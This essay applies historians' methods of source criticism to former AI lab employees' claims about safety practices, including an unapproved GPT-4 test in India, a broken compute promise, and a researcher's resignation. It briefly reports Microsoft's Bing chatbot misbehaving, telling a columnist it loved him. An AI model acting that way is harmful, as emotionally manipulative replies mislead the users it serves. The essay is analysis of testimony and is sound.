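Langlois and Seignobos warned against trusting or rejecting a document as a whole. A deed of sale contains a date, a place, a seller, a buyer and a price, and the clerk may have known some of these and guessed the others.

Three claims that Kokotajlo made in a June 2024 New York Times interview, reprinted in the NZ Herald, need separate assessments rather than a single judgment of his reliability. He said that in 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but nothing much changed. Kokotajlo took part in that conversation, so he observed it first-hand. He also said that the deployment safety board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that was supposed to review new models for major risks, rarely seemed to slow anything down. An employee could see releases going ahead, but not necessarily what the board had asked for in private.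 Finally, he said that Microsoft had tested a new model in India without the board's approval, but he had only heard this from someone else.

The first observer of a conversation can be anyone who took part in it or overheard it. For a contract, it can be anyone who has read it. A claim that something did not happen is harder to trace because there was no event to observe. If the claim is that a board did not approve a test, the first observer has to be someone who would have known if it had, such as a board member or the person who should have asked for approval.

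A claim usually becomes weaker evidence each time someone repeats it. The earlier witness had a likelihood ratio of 4 (0.8 against 0.2). If each retelling reverses the claim one time in ten, then after one retelling the listener hears a true claim affirmed with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74, and a false one with probability 0.26. The ratio falls to about 2.8 after one retelling, 2.2 after two and 1.5 after five. If ten newspapers print the fifth version, their agreement does not restore the strength lost in the earlier retellings.

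Some chains end at an unnamed person or at a phrase like "employees believed". Whoever first made the claim may have been guessing. It is reasonable to draw such a source with a question mark and count it as somewhere between no observer and one.

### How copies give themselves away

Witnesses do not always say where they got a claim, and sometimes they have forgotten. Textual scholars face a worse version of this problem, because the scribes who copied ancient books are long dead and seldom recorded which manuscript they were copying. In the nineteenth century, scholars such as Karl Lachmann learned to draw family trees of manuscripts from the mistakes in them. Two copies of a poem may share the right word only because the poet wrote it. But if they leave out the same line or contain the same nonsense, one scribe probably copied the other, or both copied a third manuscript that already had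 the mistake.

A shared error is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct detail. Suppose independent witnesses each get a certain detail right 90% of the time and make one particular mistake about it 1% of the time. Two independent witnesses will both get it right with probability 0.81. If one faithfully copies the other, the probability is 0.9, so a shared correct detail hardly favours copying. Two independent witnesses will both make the mistake with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, whereas a witness and her copyist will do so with probability one in 100, so the shared mistake favours copying by 100 to 1.

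The French historian Marc Bloch came across a mistake of this kind as a soldier in the First World War and described it in a 1921 essay on false news. His regiment had captured a German who was a merchant from Bremen in civilian life. Behind the lines, men were soon saying that he had been a merchant in Braisne, a nearby French town, and must have been a spy living there before the war. The two names sound somewhat alike in French. Anyone who spoke of the merchant of Braisne was probably repeating a story that began when someone misheard Bremen as Braisne.

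But Bloch also thought the mistake caught on because the soldiers already believed that German spies were everywhere. Two men with that belief might each have misheard "Bremen" in the same way. Textual scholars have a similar problem with easy errors, such as skipping between lines that end in the same word, because scribes often make them independently. A shared error is good evidence of copying only if people would be unlikely to make it separately. Former employees who share an expectation can also make the same mistake without having talked to each other.

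Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" appeared in the New York Times in June 2024. The Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2024) quoted it that August in *Exodus at OpenAI*, and Fortune (2025) quoted it again in an article about the "OpenAI Files", a dossier compiled by two watchdog groups. All these quotations trace back to Leike, so they count as evidence from one observer. One version spells "backseat" as a single word, but copy editors often make that change independently, so it is weak evidence of which article drew on which. A shared date error would be more useful. The 2025 article puts Leike's departure in "early 2024", although he resigned in May, and a later article with the same mistake would quite likely have taken it from there.

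Odd details work differently from errors. If two people both mention that a manager announced a decision while eating a bowl of cereal, they are unlikely to have invented the cereal separately. Either both were there or one got the story from the other. In *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004), the philosopher of history Aviezer Tucker says historians first compare how probable the similarities between reports would be if the reports had a common cause and if they had separate causes. They ask what the common cause was only after that, and it may be the event itself or somebody's earlier story about it. The cereal is strong evidence of a common cause, but it doesn't show whether that cause was the announcement itself or a story about it.

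In a 2016 paper on multiple testimonies, Tucker adds that agreement between independent witnesses is stronger evidence when the claim they agree on was improbable beforehand. Two strangers could easily both call a company reckless, but they would be very unlikely to name the same untested model by chance.

### When small differences help

Bernheim thought that two people who watch the same event will never notice exactly the same details and describe them in the same way, so close agreement in both content and form points to copying. Bloch observed in *The Historian's Craft* that agreement can support a pair of witnesses or discredit them, depending on how far it goes. Every account of Waterloo unsurprisingly has Napoleon losing, but two independent accounts would be very unlikely to describe his defeat in the same sentences.

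Lawyers and theologians had long used the same idea to defend witnesses who contradict each other on minor points. William Paley, an English clergyman, wrote in 1794 that human testimony usually has "substantial truth under circumstantial variety". If one employee remembers a meeting on Tuesday with six people and another remembers it on Wednesday with seven, at least they haven't learned a common script.

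The rule fails in several situations. Retelling a story also introduces differences, as Bloch's merchant shows, so a garbled copy can look like an independent account. Someone who knows the rule can add a few discrepancies on purpose. Conversely, two honest people who have each read the same contract should quote it identically. And if witnesses differ on the main point, such as whether the tests took place, someone has to resolve the contradiction, however independent it makes them look.

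Sometimes the difference comes from the person who wrote the account down. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. Piedmont Exedra reported her as saying that managers told her at the end of 2024 that the superalignment team and her own team, which prepared for the risks of human-level AI, were both to close. But Sharon Goldman had reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had already dissolved the superalignment team after Leike left. Campbell may have misremembered the date, or the court reporter may have conflated the two closures. It would be a mistake to treat the discrepancy as a sign of her independence before checking the transcript. Either way, she observed firsthand what happened to her own team.

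### The test in India

Kokotajlo's claim about India has at least five parts, and different people were in a position to observe each of them.

| Part of the claim | Who could have observed it |
|---|---|
| Microsoft tested a new Bing chatbot in India in 2022 | Users in India, Microsoft staff |
| The chatbot ran on an unreleased version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model | Engineers who worked on it |
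| The joint safety board had not approved the test | Members of that board, whoever ran the test |
| The safety board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely | Members of that board |
| It then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely | Members of that board, people responsible for the release |

There is evidence of a test independent of Kokotajlo. In November 2022 a user in India described the chatbot's behaviour on Microsoft's support forum. Journalists wrote about the post the following February, after the chatbot had told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) and The Decoder, in *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*, reported on the early trials, and The Decoder added that Microsoft had apparently tested the chatbot in Indonesia too. The complaint came from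 one member of the public, who saw the chatbot misbehave but could not see which model it ran on or who had approved it.

Microsoft disputed the rest. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the New York Times that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. In 2023 the company had told Semafor, more vaguely, that its chat tests in India used "earlier models".

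Microsoft later changed its account. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarised an investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in the New Yorker in April 2026. It reported that, after the New Yorker article appeared, Microsoft confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The date of the confirmation is less certain than the reversal itself, because the outlet was relaying another publication's story.

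The reversal concerned the model, but Kokotajlo's main complaint was the missing approval. Farrow and Marantz agreed with him about that in the New Yorker. According to Madhyamam Online, they wrote that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the safety board, against OpenAI's advice. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal also wrote, in a book excerpt summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors about the unapproved test. Both accounts draw on insiders.

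The accounts from the New Yorker, Hagey and Kokotajlo may trace back to fewer than three people. Tasha McCauley, then a director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. She observed Altman's silence first-hand because she was at the meeting. She learned of the missing approval second-hand, as Kokotajlo did, and the same colleague could have told them both. If Hagey got the story from McCauley or another director, her account adds no new observer of the missing approval either. *OpenAI #12*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, calls Hagey's account the best-researched version of Altman's dismissal, but that recommendation doesn't add a witness.

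The word "board" makes miscounting even easier, because it means the joint safety board in Kokotajlo's account and OpenAI's directors in Hagey's. Evidence that the directors didn't know about the test doesn't confirm that the safety board didn't know either. The two accounts also differ on what OpenAI knew. If the company advised Microsoft against the test, somebody at OpenAI knew about it in advance, whereas Kokotajlo said that the safety board found out from reports of strange behaviour. Both can be true if the person who gave the advice never told the safety board. The difference is at least some evidence that the New Yorker was not simply repeating the Times.

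Jacob Hilton, another signer of the 2024 letter, told the New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored". He could have seen how colleagues reacted, so he may be a first observer of the inaction. But he spoke after Kokotajlo's version was in print, and his remark does not show who told him that the approval was missing.

Microsoft stated in 2023 that it and OpenAI had set up the safety board's procedures in 2021 and had used them to review GPT-4. This seems to conflict with Shaw's remark about a predecessor, although the board may have been given its name after the procedures were set up. The main question remains open, because a review before GPT-4's public release in 2023 doesn't rule out an unapproved test in 2022.

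No named person has yet emerged as a first observer of the missing approval. But the claim is more credible than it was in June 2024, because someone in the chain behind Kokotajlo knew, or guessed correctly, which model was running in India, while the company's spokesman got it wrong. That makes it more likely that the chain began with somebody well placed, though it doesn't prove that this person knew what the safety board had decided. An engineer might easily know which model was running without knowing the board's decision.

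Both accounts in the dispute of June 2024 were probably second-hand, because a company spokesman usually has to rely on what colleagues tell him. The account from Kokotajlo, the former employee, proved right about the model. One case can't establish how often such claims are right, but it does show that "he only heard about it" is a reason to look for the person who told him rather than assume the claim is false. Kokotajlo made that search possible by saying that someone had told him. If he had simply asserted that Microsoft tested the model without approval, readers would have taken him for an eyewitness.

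Two similar stories need to be traced separately. Hagey reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released a different model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that no nonprofit board should accept such conduct. Schizer was assuming the lawyer's facts, as expert witnesses often do, so he was not another observer of the Turbo events. All three stories might support a claim that Altman misled people about safety reviews, but neither of these two adds a witness to what happened in India.

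### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, to be used over four years. The company published this promise, so only the claim that OpenAI broke it needs to be traced to the person who first observed it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the team, made that claim on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024, saying that the company had used the promise to recruit people and then failed to keep it. Zvi summarised the interview in *OpenAI #8* but urged readers to go to the recording instead. Editors of ancient texts likewise discard a copy when its original survives. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner that spring, which gives him a reason to resent the company. That affects his reliability but not his place in the chain of sources. He could see when the team lacked computing power, but it is less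 clear whether he saw the figures for the whole team or heard them from its leaders.

Leike, as one of the team's leaders, would have known those figures. In his resignation posts, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He observed a shortage first-hand, but he did not say in those posts that OpenAI had broken the 20% promise. Kokotajlo's statement, which Zvi reprinted, was broader. He had hoped OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its models improved, and he said it "never made this pivot". Aschenbrenner, Leike and Kokotajlo made three different claims, so they are not three witnesses to the broken promise.

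Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never kept the promise. Two months later, five senators wrote to Altman asking whether he planned to honour it. Their letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2024), cites OpenAI's announcement and the Fortune article in a footnote. This makes its sources unusually easy to trace and shows that the senators were not additional observers. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported, also citing insiders, that the team's actual share was 1% to 2%.

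We can therefore only give a range for the number of first observers. Aschenbrenner is the only one who has said under his own name that the promise was broken. The anonymous sources for Fortune and the New Yorker may include several more observers, or they may be Aschenbrenner and Leike, or the same two or three people may have spoken to both publications. A reporter could narrow the range without exposing anyone by saying how many of her sources had seen the allocation themselves and whether any had already spoken in public.

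The promise also changed as people repeated it. The senators wrote of "20 percent of its computing resources", which leaves out "secured to date" and the four-year period. The promise is easy to shorten this way, so the same omission elsewhere would be weak evidence of copying, but it affects whether the promise was broken. OpenAI kept buying more computing resources, so a fifth of what it had in July 2023 soon became a much smaller fraction of its total. If the insiders' 1% to 2% was a share of some later total, the gap between promise and delivery was smaller than a comparison with 20% suggests, though it could still have been large.

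### Half the safety staff

In August 2024, news outlets reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term safety of human-level AI had left. The number came from Kokotajlo, who told Sharon Goldman that about 16 of roughly 30 remained. He had left in April, so he could not have seen the later departures from inside, though he still had friends at the company.

The people who left are better observers of most of the individual departures than Kokotajlo is. Sharon Goldman's article names ten of them, including Sutskever, Leike and the co-founder John Schulman. Adding Kokotajlo and Saunders makes twelve, close to the fourteen departures that Kokotajlo's figures imply, if he would have counted all twelve as safety staff. Anyone can check whether a named researcher still works at a company, so this part of the claim hardly depends on his word.

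The figure of 30 depends on his judgment, because he decided who belonged to the group. If he had counted 40 people, the same fourteen departures would have come to 35% instead of 47%. Some of the superalignment researchers who stayed had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects, which makes the group even harder to define. Articles that repeat the proportion all rely on one person's count.

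Why these people left is a separate claim, and each of them is the first observer of their own reason. Kokotajlo told Sharon Goldman that he couldn't speak for all of them, but he suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to human-level AI and not ready for it. He also said it felt as if Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been "consolidating power" since the board crisis, but admitted that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes. Both remarks are inferences. He knew first-hand why he himself had left, but the others would each have to be asked, and some may have left for a better job.

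## Checking whether shared beliefs came before the observations

Two former employees can reach the same conclusion without hearing it from each other, because both believed something like it before they saw the events they report. Tracing who told whom will not reveal this kind of link, so an evaluator needs to know when each person formed the belief and when she saw what she now reports.

### How an outlook links people who never meet

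Two students in different countries who never meet might both decide that companies building advanced AI will cut corners under commercial pressure. That belief makes each of them more likely to apply to a frontier lab, since the effective altruism movement's careers service recommends such jobs to people with that worry. Once hired, each is more likely to ask for a safety post, where the work is to look for things that could go wrong. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities will notice that a release date leaves only four days for testing, while someone who designs the payment page probably won't. The belief also affects how an employee interprets the four days. A worried employee may conclude that the company is taking risks with public safety, while a colleague may conclude that managers thought the model too weak to need more testing.

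Some of this selection favours the labs. People who already thought a lab was reckless would mostly have refused to join it, so the worried people who did join presumably trusted it somewhat or hoped to improve it. Saunders told the New York Times, in the report that the NZ Herald reprinted, that he "did not sign up for this attitude" of releasing things first and fixing them afterwards. If he remembers his expectations correctly, his complaint is better evidence than the same complaint from someone who had expected the worst of OpenAI.

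Employees can also form a shared outlook on the job. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) writes that people at the labs "operate with a religious energy" and that living in such a place distorts anyone's sense of technical progress. He adds that many insiders bet on AI early and were repeatedly right, which doesn't mean their next forecast will be right. If Lambert is correct, two people could arrive with no opinion about AI and leave with the same exaggerated one. Asking what they believed before they joined would not reveal this shared influence.

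### Reports of events and verdicts

A prior worry weakens the evidence from a verdict such as "reckless" much more than the evidence from a report of an event. Suppose an employee who joined without that worry would call the lab reckless with probability 0.5 if it were reckless and 0.1 if it were careful. Her verdict has a likelihood ratio of 5. For a colleague who joined already worried, those probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.5, which gives a ratio of only 1.6.

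Suppose the claim is that the lab released a model before a particular test had finished. In this made-up example, the unworried employee would report this with probability 0.4 if it were true and 0.04 if it were false. The worried employee might report it with probability 0.6 if it were true, because she thinks it matters, and 0.06 if it were false, because she is quicker to mistake minor remaining work for an unfinished test. Both ratios are 10, so the two reports are equally strong evidence. A strong enough conviction could also distort a report of an event, but an event leaves less room for interpretation than a verdict does.

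The difference grows with the number of witnesses. Five unworried employees who separately call the lab reckless would multiply the odds by 5⁵, or 3,125, while five worried ones would multiply them by 1.6⁵, or about 10. The ratios can be multiplied because each one already accounts for the worry, and nothing else in the example connects the witnesses.

A listener who doesn't know their outlook cannot multiply in this way. If she thinks it equally likely that all five were worried beforehand and that none were, their five verdicts are worth

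(0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.5⁵) / (0.5 × 0.5⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵)

or about 11. That is nearly as low as if she knew that they were all worried, because five worried people would quite easily say the same thing about a careful lab and five unworried people almost never would. Good evidence that the witnesses had no such expectation when they arrived would be worth a great deal to them.

Many claims mix observation with judgment. Kokotajlo's report that Altman agreed with him about a "pivot to safety" describes an event. His complaint that "nothing much changed" afterwards depends on how much change he thought was needed, and his statement that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" is a judgment. A listener can accept the first claim almost fully and still heavily discount the last.

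### Group membership as evidence of bias

Courts have long had to decide whether a jury may hear which groups a witness belongs to. The leading American case is *United States v. Abel*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Prosecutors charged John Abel with robbing a savings and loan association in California. Kurt Ehle, who had pleaded guilty to the same robbery, testified that Abel took part. The defense called Robert Mills, who had been in prison with both men, to testify that Ehle had admitted planning to accuse Abel falsely in return for better treatment from the government.

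The prosecutor responded by recalling Ehle to the stand, where he testified that he, Mills and Abel all belonged to a secret prison organisation whose members had to lie for one another. The organisation was the Aryan Brotherhood, but the trial judge kept the name from the jury. The jury convicted Abel. An appeals court overturned the conviction, reasoning that the evidence invited jurors to conclude that Mills must be lying simply because he belonged to a group that approved of lying.

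The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that bias is a relationship between a witness and a party that might lead the witness to slant his testimony, "unconsciously or otherwise". Membership of the same group tends to show bias, even without proof that the witness has adopted the group's principles, but how strongly depends on the group. The Court said that membership of a loosely knit group with no connection to the case, such as the Book of the Month Club, would support little or no inference of bias. The jury could hear about the gang's creed because it showed how strong Mills's motive was.

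Effective altruism has no rule that members must lie for one another, so membership is very weak evidence about whether a former employee is honest. But part of the movement is concerned with the danger these witnesses describe, so membership has some bearing on their verdicts and forecasts. A former employee's attendance at the movement's conferences is therefore fair to bring up when she says that a lab is gambling with human survival, but nearly irrelevant when she says that a contract contained a certain clause.

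*Abel* also differs from the labs' case because Mills shared a group with the man he was trying to help, whereas the former employees share one mainly with each other, and sometimes with managers and investors of the company they accuse. A court would normally suspect that a witness with ties to a company's managers or investors would be too kind to the company. The Court in *Abel* also decided only that the jurors could hear the evidence of shared membership, and they remained free to believe Mills.

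### Statements made before the motive

People accused of inventing a story often reply that they have been saying the same thing all along. *Tome v. United States* (1995) set out when their earlier statements can be used to rebut the accusation. Matthew Tome's young daughter lived mainly with him after her parents divorced. While she was staying with her mother in the summer of 1990, allegations emerged that he had sexually abused her. The defence argued that the accusation was made up so that she would not have to return to him. To support the child's testimony, the prosecution called six witnesses who repeated what she had told them.

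The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the trial court should not have admitted those statements for this purpose, because the child had made them after the alleged motive arose. Timing can rule out a motive's influence only on statements made before the motive existed. If a wish to stay with her mother could produce false testimony at the trial, it could also have produced false statements to a babysitter or a doctor months earlier.

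Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought the majority had turned a good rule of thumb into too rigid a rule. A later statement may still have some value, for example if the speaker made it spontaneously or when her motive was much weaker. Someone reading the news isn't bound by rules about what a jury may hear, so she can follow Breyer and give later statements a little weight. She can still use the majority's reasoning to decide which statements deserve the most. If a researcher resigns in September and repeats the same accusation in ten interviews in October, the interviews are almost no evidence against a charge that he wants fame. An email to his manager in March making the same accusation would be much stronger evidence.

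The timing rule needs care because critics make two charges that call for opposite evidence. One is that a witness made up his alarm recently, for money, attention or revenge. Proof that he was already alarmed five years ago answers that charge well. The other is that he came to the lab already convinced and saw what he expected to see, and the same proof supports this charge. To answer it, he needs records showing that he once had a higher opinion of the company and what later changed his mind.

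Between them, the two cases suggest some questions to put to a former employee:

- What did she believe about AI, and about this company in particular, before she joined, and does a dated record of it exist?
- Does the group she belongs to have anything to do with the claim she is making, and does it expect anything of its members beyond an opinion?
- Is she also tied to the people she accuses?
- What motive do her critics allege, and when would it have arisen?
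- Did she tell anyone about the event before that date?
- Did something she saw change her mind, and would it have changed the mind of a colleague who arrived without her worries?

### Coxon before the labs

We know more of the dates needed to answer these questions for Jacob Coxon's career than for most. Goertzel reports that Coxon won a silver medal for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied mathematics at Cambridge and worked for a time as a biostatistician. He then spent about three years on pretraining, the stage when a model learns most of its abilities from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and from the summer of 2026 at Anthropic.

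Accounts of how long he spent at Anthropic conflict. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), gives four months but also gives his start date as July, and July to September 8 is ten weeks at most. Some critics say six weeks. Either way, he made nearly all his observations of frontier labs at OpenAI. Yet the headline of *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, describes him as alarmed by what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab", above a picture of Anthropic's logo. The report itself correctly divides the three years between the two companies.

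Goertzel's case that Coxon's beliefs came before his observations depends on two items from before he worked at either company. One is a 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London institution that calls itself a college of political technology. Newspeak House's own *Fellowship* page lists Coxon in the 2021 cohort and describes his interest as "Applying mathematics and data science to inefficient markets".

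The entry mentions neither AI nor effective altruism, although a fellow in the same cohort listed the history of AI and reinforcement learning, and one in the next cohort listed effective altruism. Coxon's other contemporaries worked on subjects including refugee settlements, online misinformation and discrimination in the rental market. Goertzel says that Newspeak House has "reportedly" taken money from two effective altruism funds. Even if it has, a grant to a college is weak evidence of what one of its fellows believed. By the standard of *Abel*, this membership suggests little bias, much like membership of the book club.

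The other item is a $20,159 award in 2022 from the Good Ventures Foundation, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Goertzel takes this from the Capital Research Center, which says it found the award in the foundation's filings. Two records support parts of this account. Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*, a copy of a grant record, shows that in February 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $4.8 million over two years for people early in their careers who wanted to work or study to improve the long-term future. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF*, its tax return for the year to June 2023, states that the foundation gave individuals money for travel, study or similar purposes.

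Neither of these facts connects Coxon to the money. A primary record that names him confirms the fellowship, but none yet confirms the award, so his name and the exact sum depend on the think tank's reading. Checking the grant lists in the foundation's returns for 2022 and 2023 could settle the question.

If the award was real, it is much better evidence than the fellowship. Open Philanthropy asked people to apply, and it described the programme as part of its effort to get more people working on the long-run future. Applicants probably had to show some interest in that. So Goertzel may well be right that Coxon was worried about AI, or at least about the distant future, before he trained a large model.

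But someone could worry about the long-term future in 2022 without thinking OpenAI was irresponsible. Coxon then spent three years making models more capable, which would be odd if he already thought the companies were risking everyone's lives. Goertzel's explanation is that Coxon wanted to change the labs from within. Coxon may instead have thought the work acceptable at first and later changed his mind. The grant can't distinguish between these explanations, but messages he sent to friends or colleagues in 2023 or 2024 could.

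Goertzel's complaint about how Coxon was presented is fair. Millions of readers met Coxon as an engineer who became alarmed by his own work, and much of his persuasiveness came from that story. A listener who learns that he was probably worried beforehand should give less weight to his verdict that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to Goertzel, Coxon also told *Time* magazine that Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, inspired him and that he hoped to do similar work. Kokotajlo's forecasts may therefore have influenced Coxon's, in which case the two men's forecasts are not fully independent.

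Coxon's earlier beliefs cast less doubt on other parts of his resignation thread. In a passage that paddo quotes, he wrote that executives choose reasonable-sounding words for journalists but "express fear privately". He is reporting something he says he heard, and other people in those conversations could confirm or deny it. Colleagues at Anthropic, and later its chief executive, publicly agreed with much of what he had written. An outlook he acquired in 2022 might explain why he minded what the executives said, but it would not have caused them to say it.

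### The dispute over his publicity

The suspicion that somebody managed Coxon's resignation rests largely on timing. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. A long interview with Kokotajlo on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. paddo attributes the timing of the Journal's article to an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time. Lambert calls the affair "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. He suspects that Coxon asked advocacy groups in advance to spread the thread, but presents this as a guess.

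On September 24 the online publication Pirate Wires made a more specific allegation in a post on X, which the forum user SmokingJoe (2026) copied to Free Republic as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. Pirate Wires wrote that Coxon had insisted he was not working with any third-party organisation. Unnamed sources told the publication that DEY., a publicity firm whose clients include many prominent AI safety advocates, was booking his interviews. One source, who Pirate Wires said had direct knowledge, said that the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and that these overlapped with Coxon's announcement. No public reply from Coxon to this report was found.

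If the allegation is true, how much it matters depends on dates that the post does not give. Coxon may have accepted help a week after his September 9 denial that he was working with anyone, when many American broadcasters wanted to interview him. He may also have meant only that no organisation had prompted him to resign. Even his critics have mostly accepted his honesty so far, but if DEY. was already working for him when he issued the denial, he said something misleading about himself, and listeners would have a reason to be more careful with claims that depend on his word alone.

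The claim about Soares may be more interesting, because advance bookings would suggest that somebody at the firm knew the resignation date. That would be good evidence of coordinated publicity, but a publicist can choose the day of an announcement without supplying its contents. Coxon's report of what executives told him in private would be weaker evidence only if somebody had suggested it to him or helped him rewrite it, and Pirate Wires does not allege that.

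### Kokotajlo's forecasts and his equity

Kokotajlo was also interested in the subject before he joined his lab, having previously worked at an AI safety organisation. The NZ Herald reports that while working there, he predicted that human-level AI might arrive in 2050. He says he shortened this forecast after seeing how quickly AI was improving, and by June 2024 he thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2027. Goertzel's idea of a fixed lens is harder to apply here, because a forecast that moved by more than twenty years has at least responded to something.

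It is less certain what caused the change in his forecast. Kokotajlo posted a detailed scenario of rapid progress, *What 2026 Looks Like*, on LessWrong in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI in 2022. Some of the change therefore probably came from published results that anyone could read, rather than from what he saw inside the company. His forecast is still reasoned, but his time as an insider adds less to it than readers of the interview might assume. A date for human-level AI is also not evidence about how OpenAI treated safety, however he reached it.

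The best sign that Kokotajlo changed his mind about OpenAI's conduct is the email in which he told his team that he had "lost confidence" in the company, which suggests that he once had it. He also says that in 2023, while he still worked there and long before he became a public critic, he urged Altman to give more attention to safety. By the logic of *Tome*, a complaint from that time would be strong evidence against the claim that he took up the cause to start a new career. But the public account of the conversation comes from Kokotajlo in 2024, so it has the same weakness as the later statements in *Tome*. A message from 2023 that mentions the conversation would not have this weakness.

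People often cite the $1.7 million in equity that he was prepared to forfeit as a reason to believe him. It is very good evidence that he was sincere. Suppose a listener initially gives a critic a 20% chance of being insincere, a 40% chance of being sincere and right, and a 40% chance of being sincere and wrong. Suppose also that a sincere person would have a 30% chance of risking most of her wealth, and an insincere person a 1% chance. After the critic takes that risk, the chance that she is insincere falls from 20% to under 1%. The chance that she is sincere and right rises from 40% to just under 50%, and so does the chance that she is sincere and wrong.

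Willingness to make sacrifices to speak out cannot distinguish the last two groups, because both believe what they are saying. Better evidence probably makes people somewhat more confident, and so more willing to make sacrifices, but long-held convictions also make people confident, with or without evidence. For the same reason, a sacrifice doesn't show that a witness is independent. Two people devoted to the same cause might each give up a fortune for it, which would be, if anything, a slight sign that they share the conviction.

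Coxon's sacrifice has the same limits but was of a different kind. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he told Axios he left two months before his stock options would have vested. Kokotajlo, by contrast, was risking equity that had already vested.

### The same ties inside the labs

A great many people with ties to effective altruism or the rationalists are helping to build the labs, so such ties are not enough to turn people against them. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a personal essay very hostile to the rationalist community, says that the community's alumni staff the labs as well as the safety institutes and the philanthropic organisations. He describes a December 2025 ceremony in Berkeley at which nearly five hundred people listened to songs and readings about the possible end of humanity. Many of them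 worked for organisations trying either to build AI or to contain it.

Moskovitz is also an investor in Anthropic. If Coxon did receive the award from Good Ventures, the same fortune paid for part of his early career and part of the company he later denounced. Hubinger has a stronger documented link to the rationalists than Coxon has, and he still works at Anthropic.

This does not fully refute the network argument, because ties can make criticism more likely even if most people who have them never criticise the lab. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 200 of them with such ties, and ten people leave and denounce it, eight of whom have ties. The network cannot be the whole explanation, even though 80% of the critics are connected, because 192 of the 200 connected employees did not denounce the lab. But connected employees were still 16 times as likely to do so as the others (4% against 0.25%).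 Nobody has published the real numbers for any frontier lab, and a list of connected critics is not enough to calculate them, because it leaves out everyone who has ties and has not criticised the company.

The argument is easier to defend if it claims that the ties predict only what people think about AI, not what they do about it. Coxon described how people who accept the danger can still build the technology. He wrote that people at Anthropic believe that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Stanciuc similarly observes that Coxon and Hubinger both think the risk is real, but one decided that the reasoning for carrying on was no longer good enough to work under, and the other decided that it was.

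Coxon and Hubinger share an outlook that may well explain why both think AI could kill everyone, so a listener should not count their agreement as two separate discoveries. But that outlook cannot by itself explain why Coxon accuses Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, because Hubinger shares it and thinks the company is trying its best. The disagreement must have another cause, perhaps what each man saw, his temperament, or what he stood to gain by staying.

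The robbery trial in *Abel* had the same feature. Ehle also belonged to the gang, whose creed required him to protect Abel, yet he was the government's chief witness against Abel. Gang membership gave the jurors a reason to doubt Mills when he helped a fellow member, but it didn't explain why Ehle had accused one. To understand that, they had to consider whether he was hoping for a deal and whether his account of the robbery was true.

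## Checking whether the witnesses influenced one another

People who join a company with no shared beliefs can still leave it telling the same story, because colleagues talk to each other. Courts often face this problem when several people accuse one defendant of similar crimes. Psychologists have also measured how much people change each other's memories of an event by discussing it.

### Why similar accusations are strong evidence

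In 1996 an Australian jury convicted a Qantas flight attendant of drugging and indecently assaulting a colleague in a hotel. Three other women who flew for the airline testified to similar experiences with him in Los Angeles, South Africa and London. They said they took a drink from him, usually a hot one, and remembered nothing more until they woke. The Queensland Court of Appeal's *The Queen v Robertson* (1997) recounts the case.

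Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that a given colleague would falsely tell this particular story about this man. The chance that four of them would do so without hearing from each other is one in a trillion. But if one woman made the story up and the others were sure to repeat it, the chance of four false accusations is one in a thousand again, so four accusers are no better evidence than one. This is why courts treat similar accusations as strong evidence, and why that inference fails if the accusers conferred.

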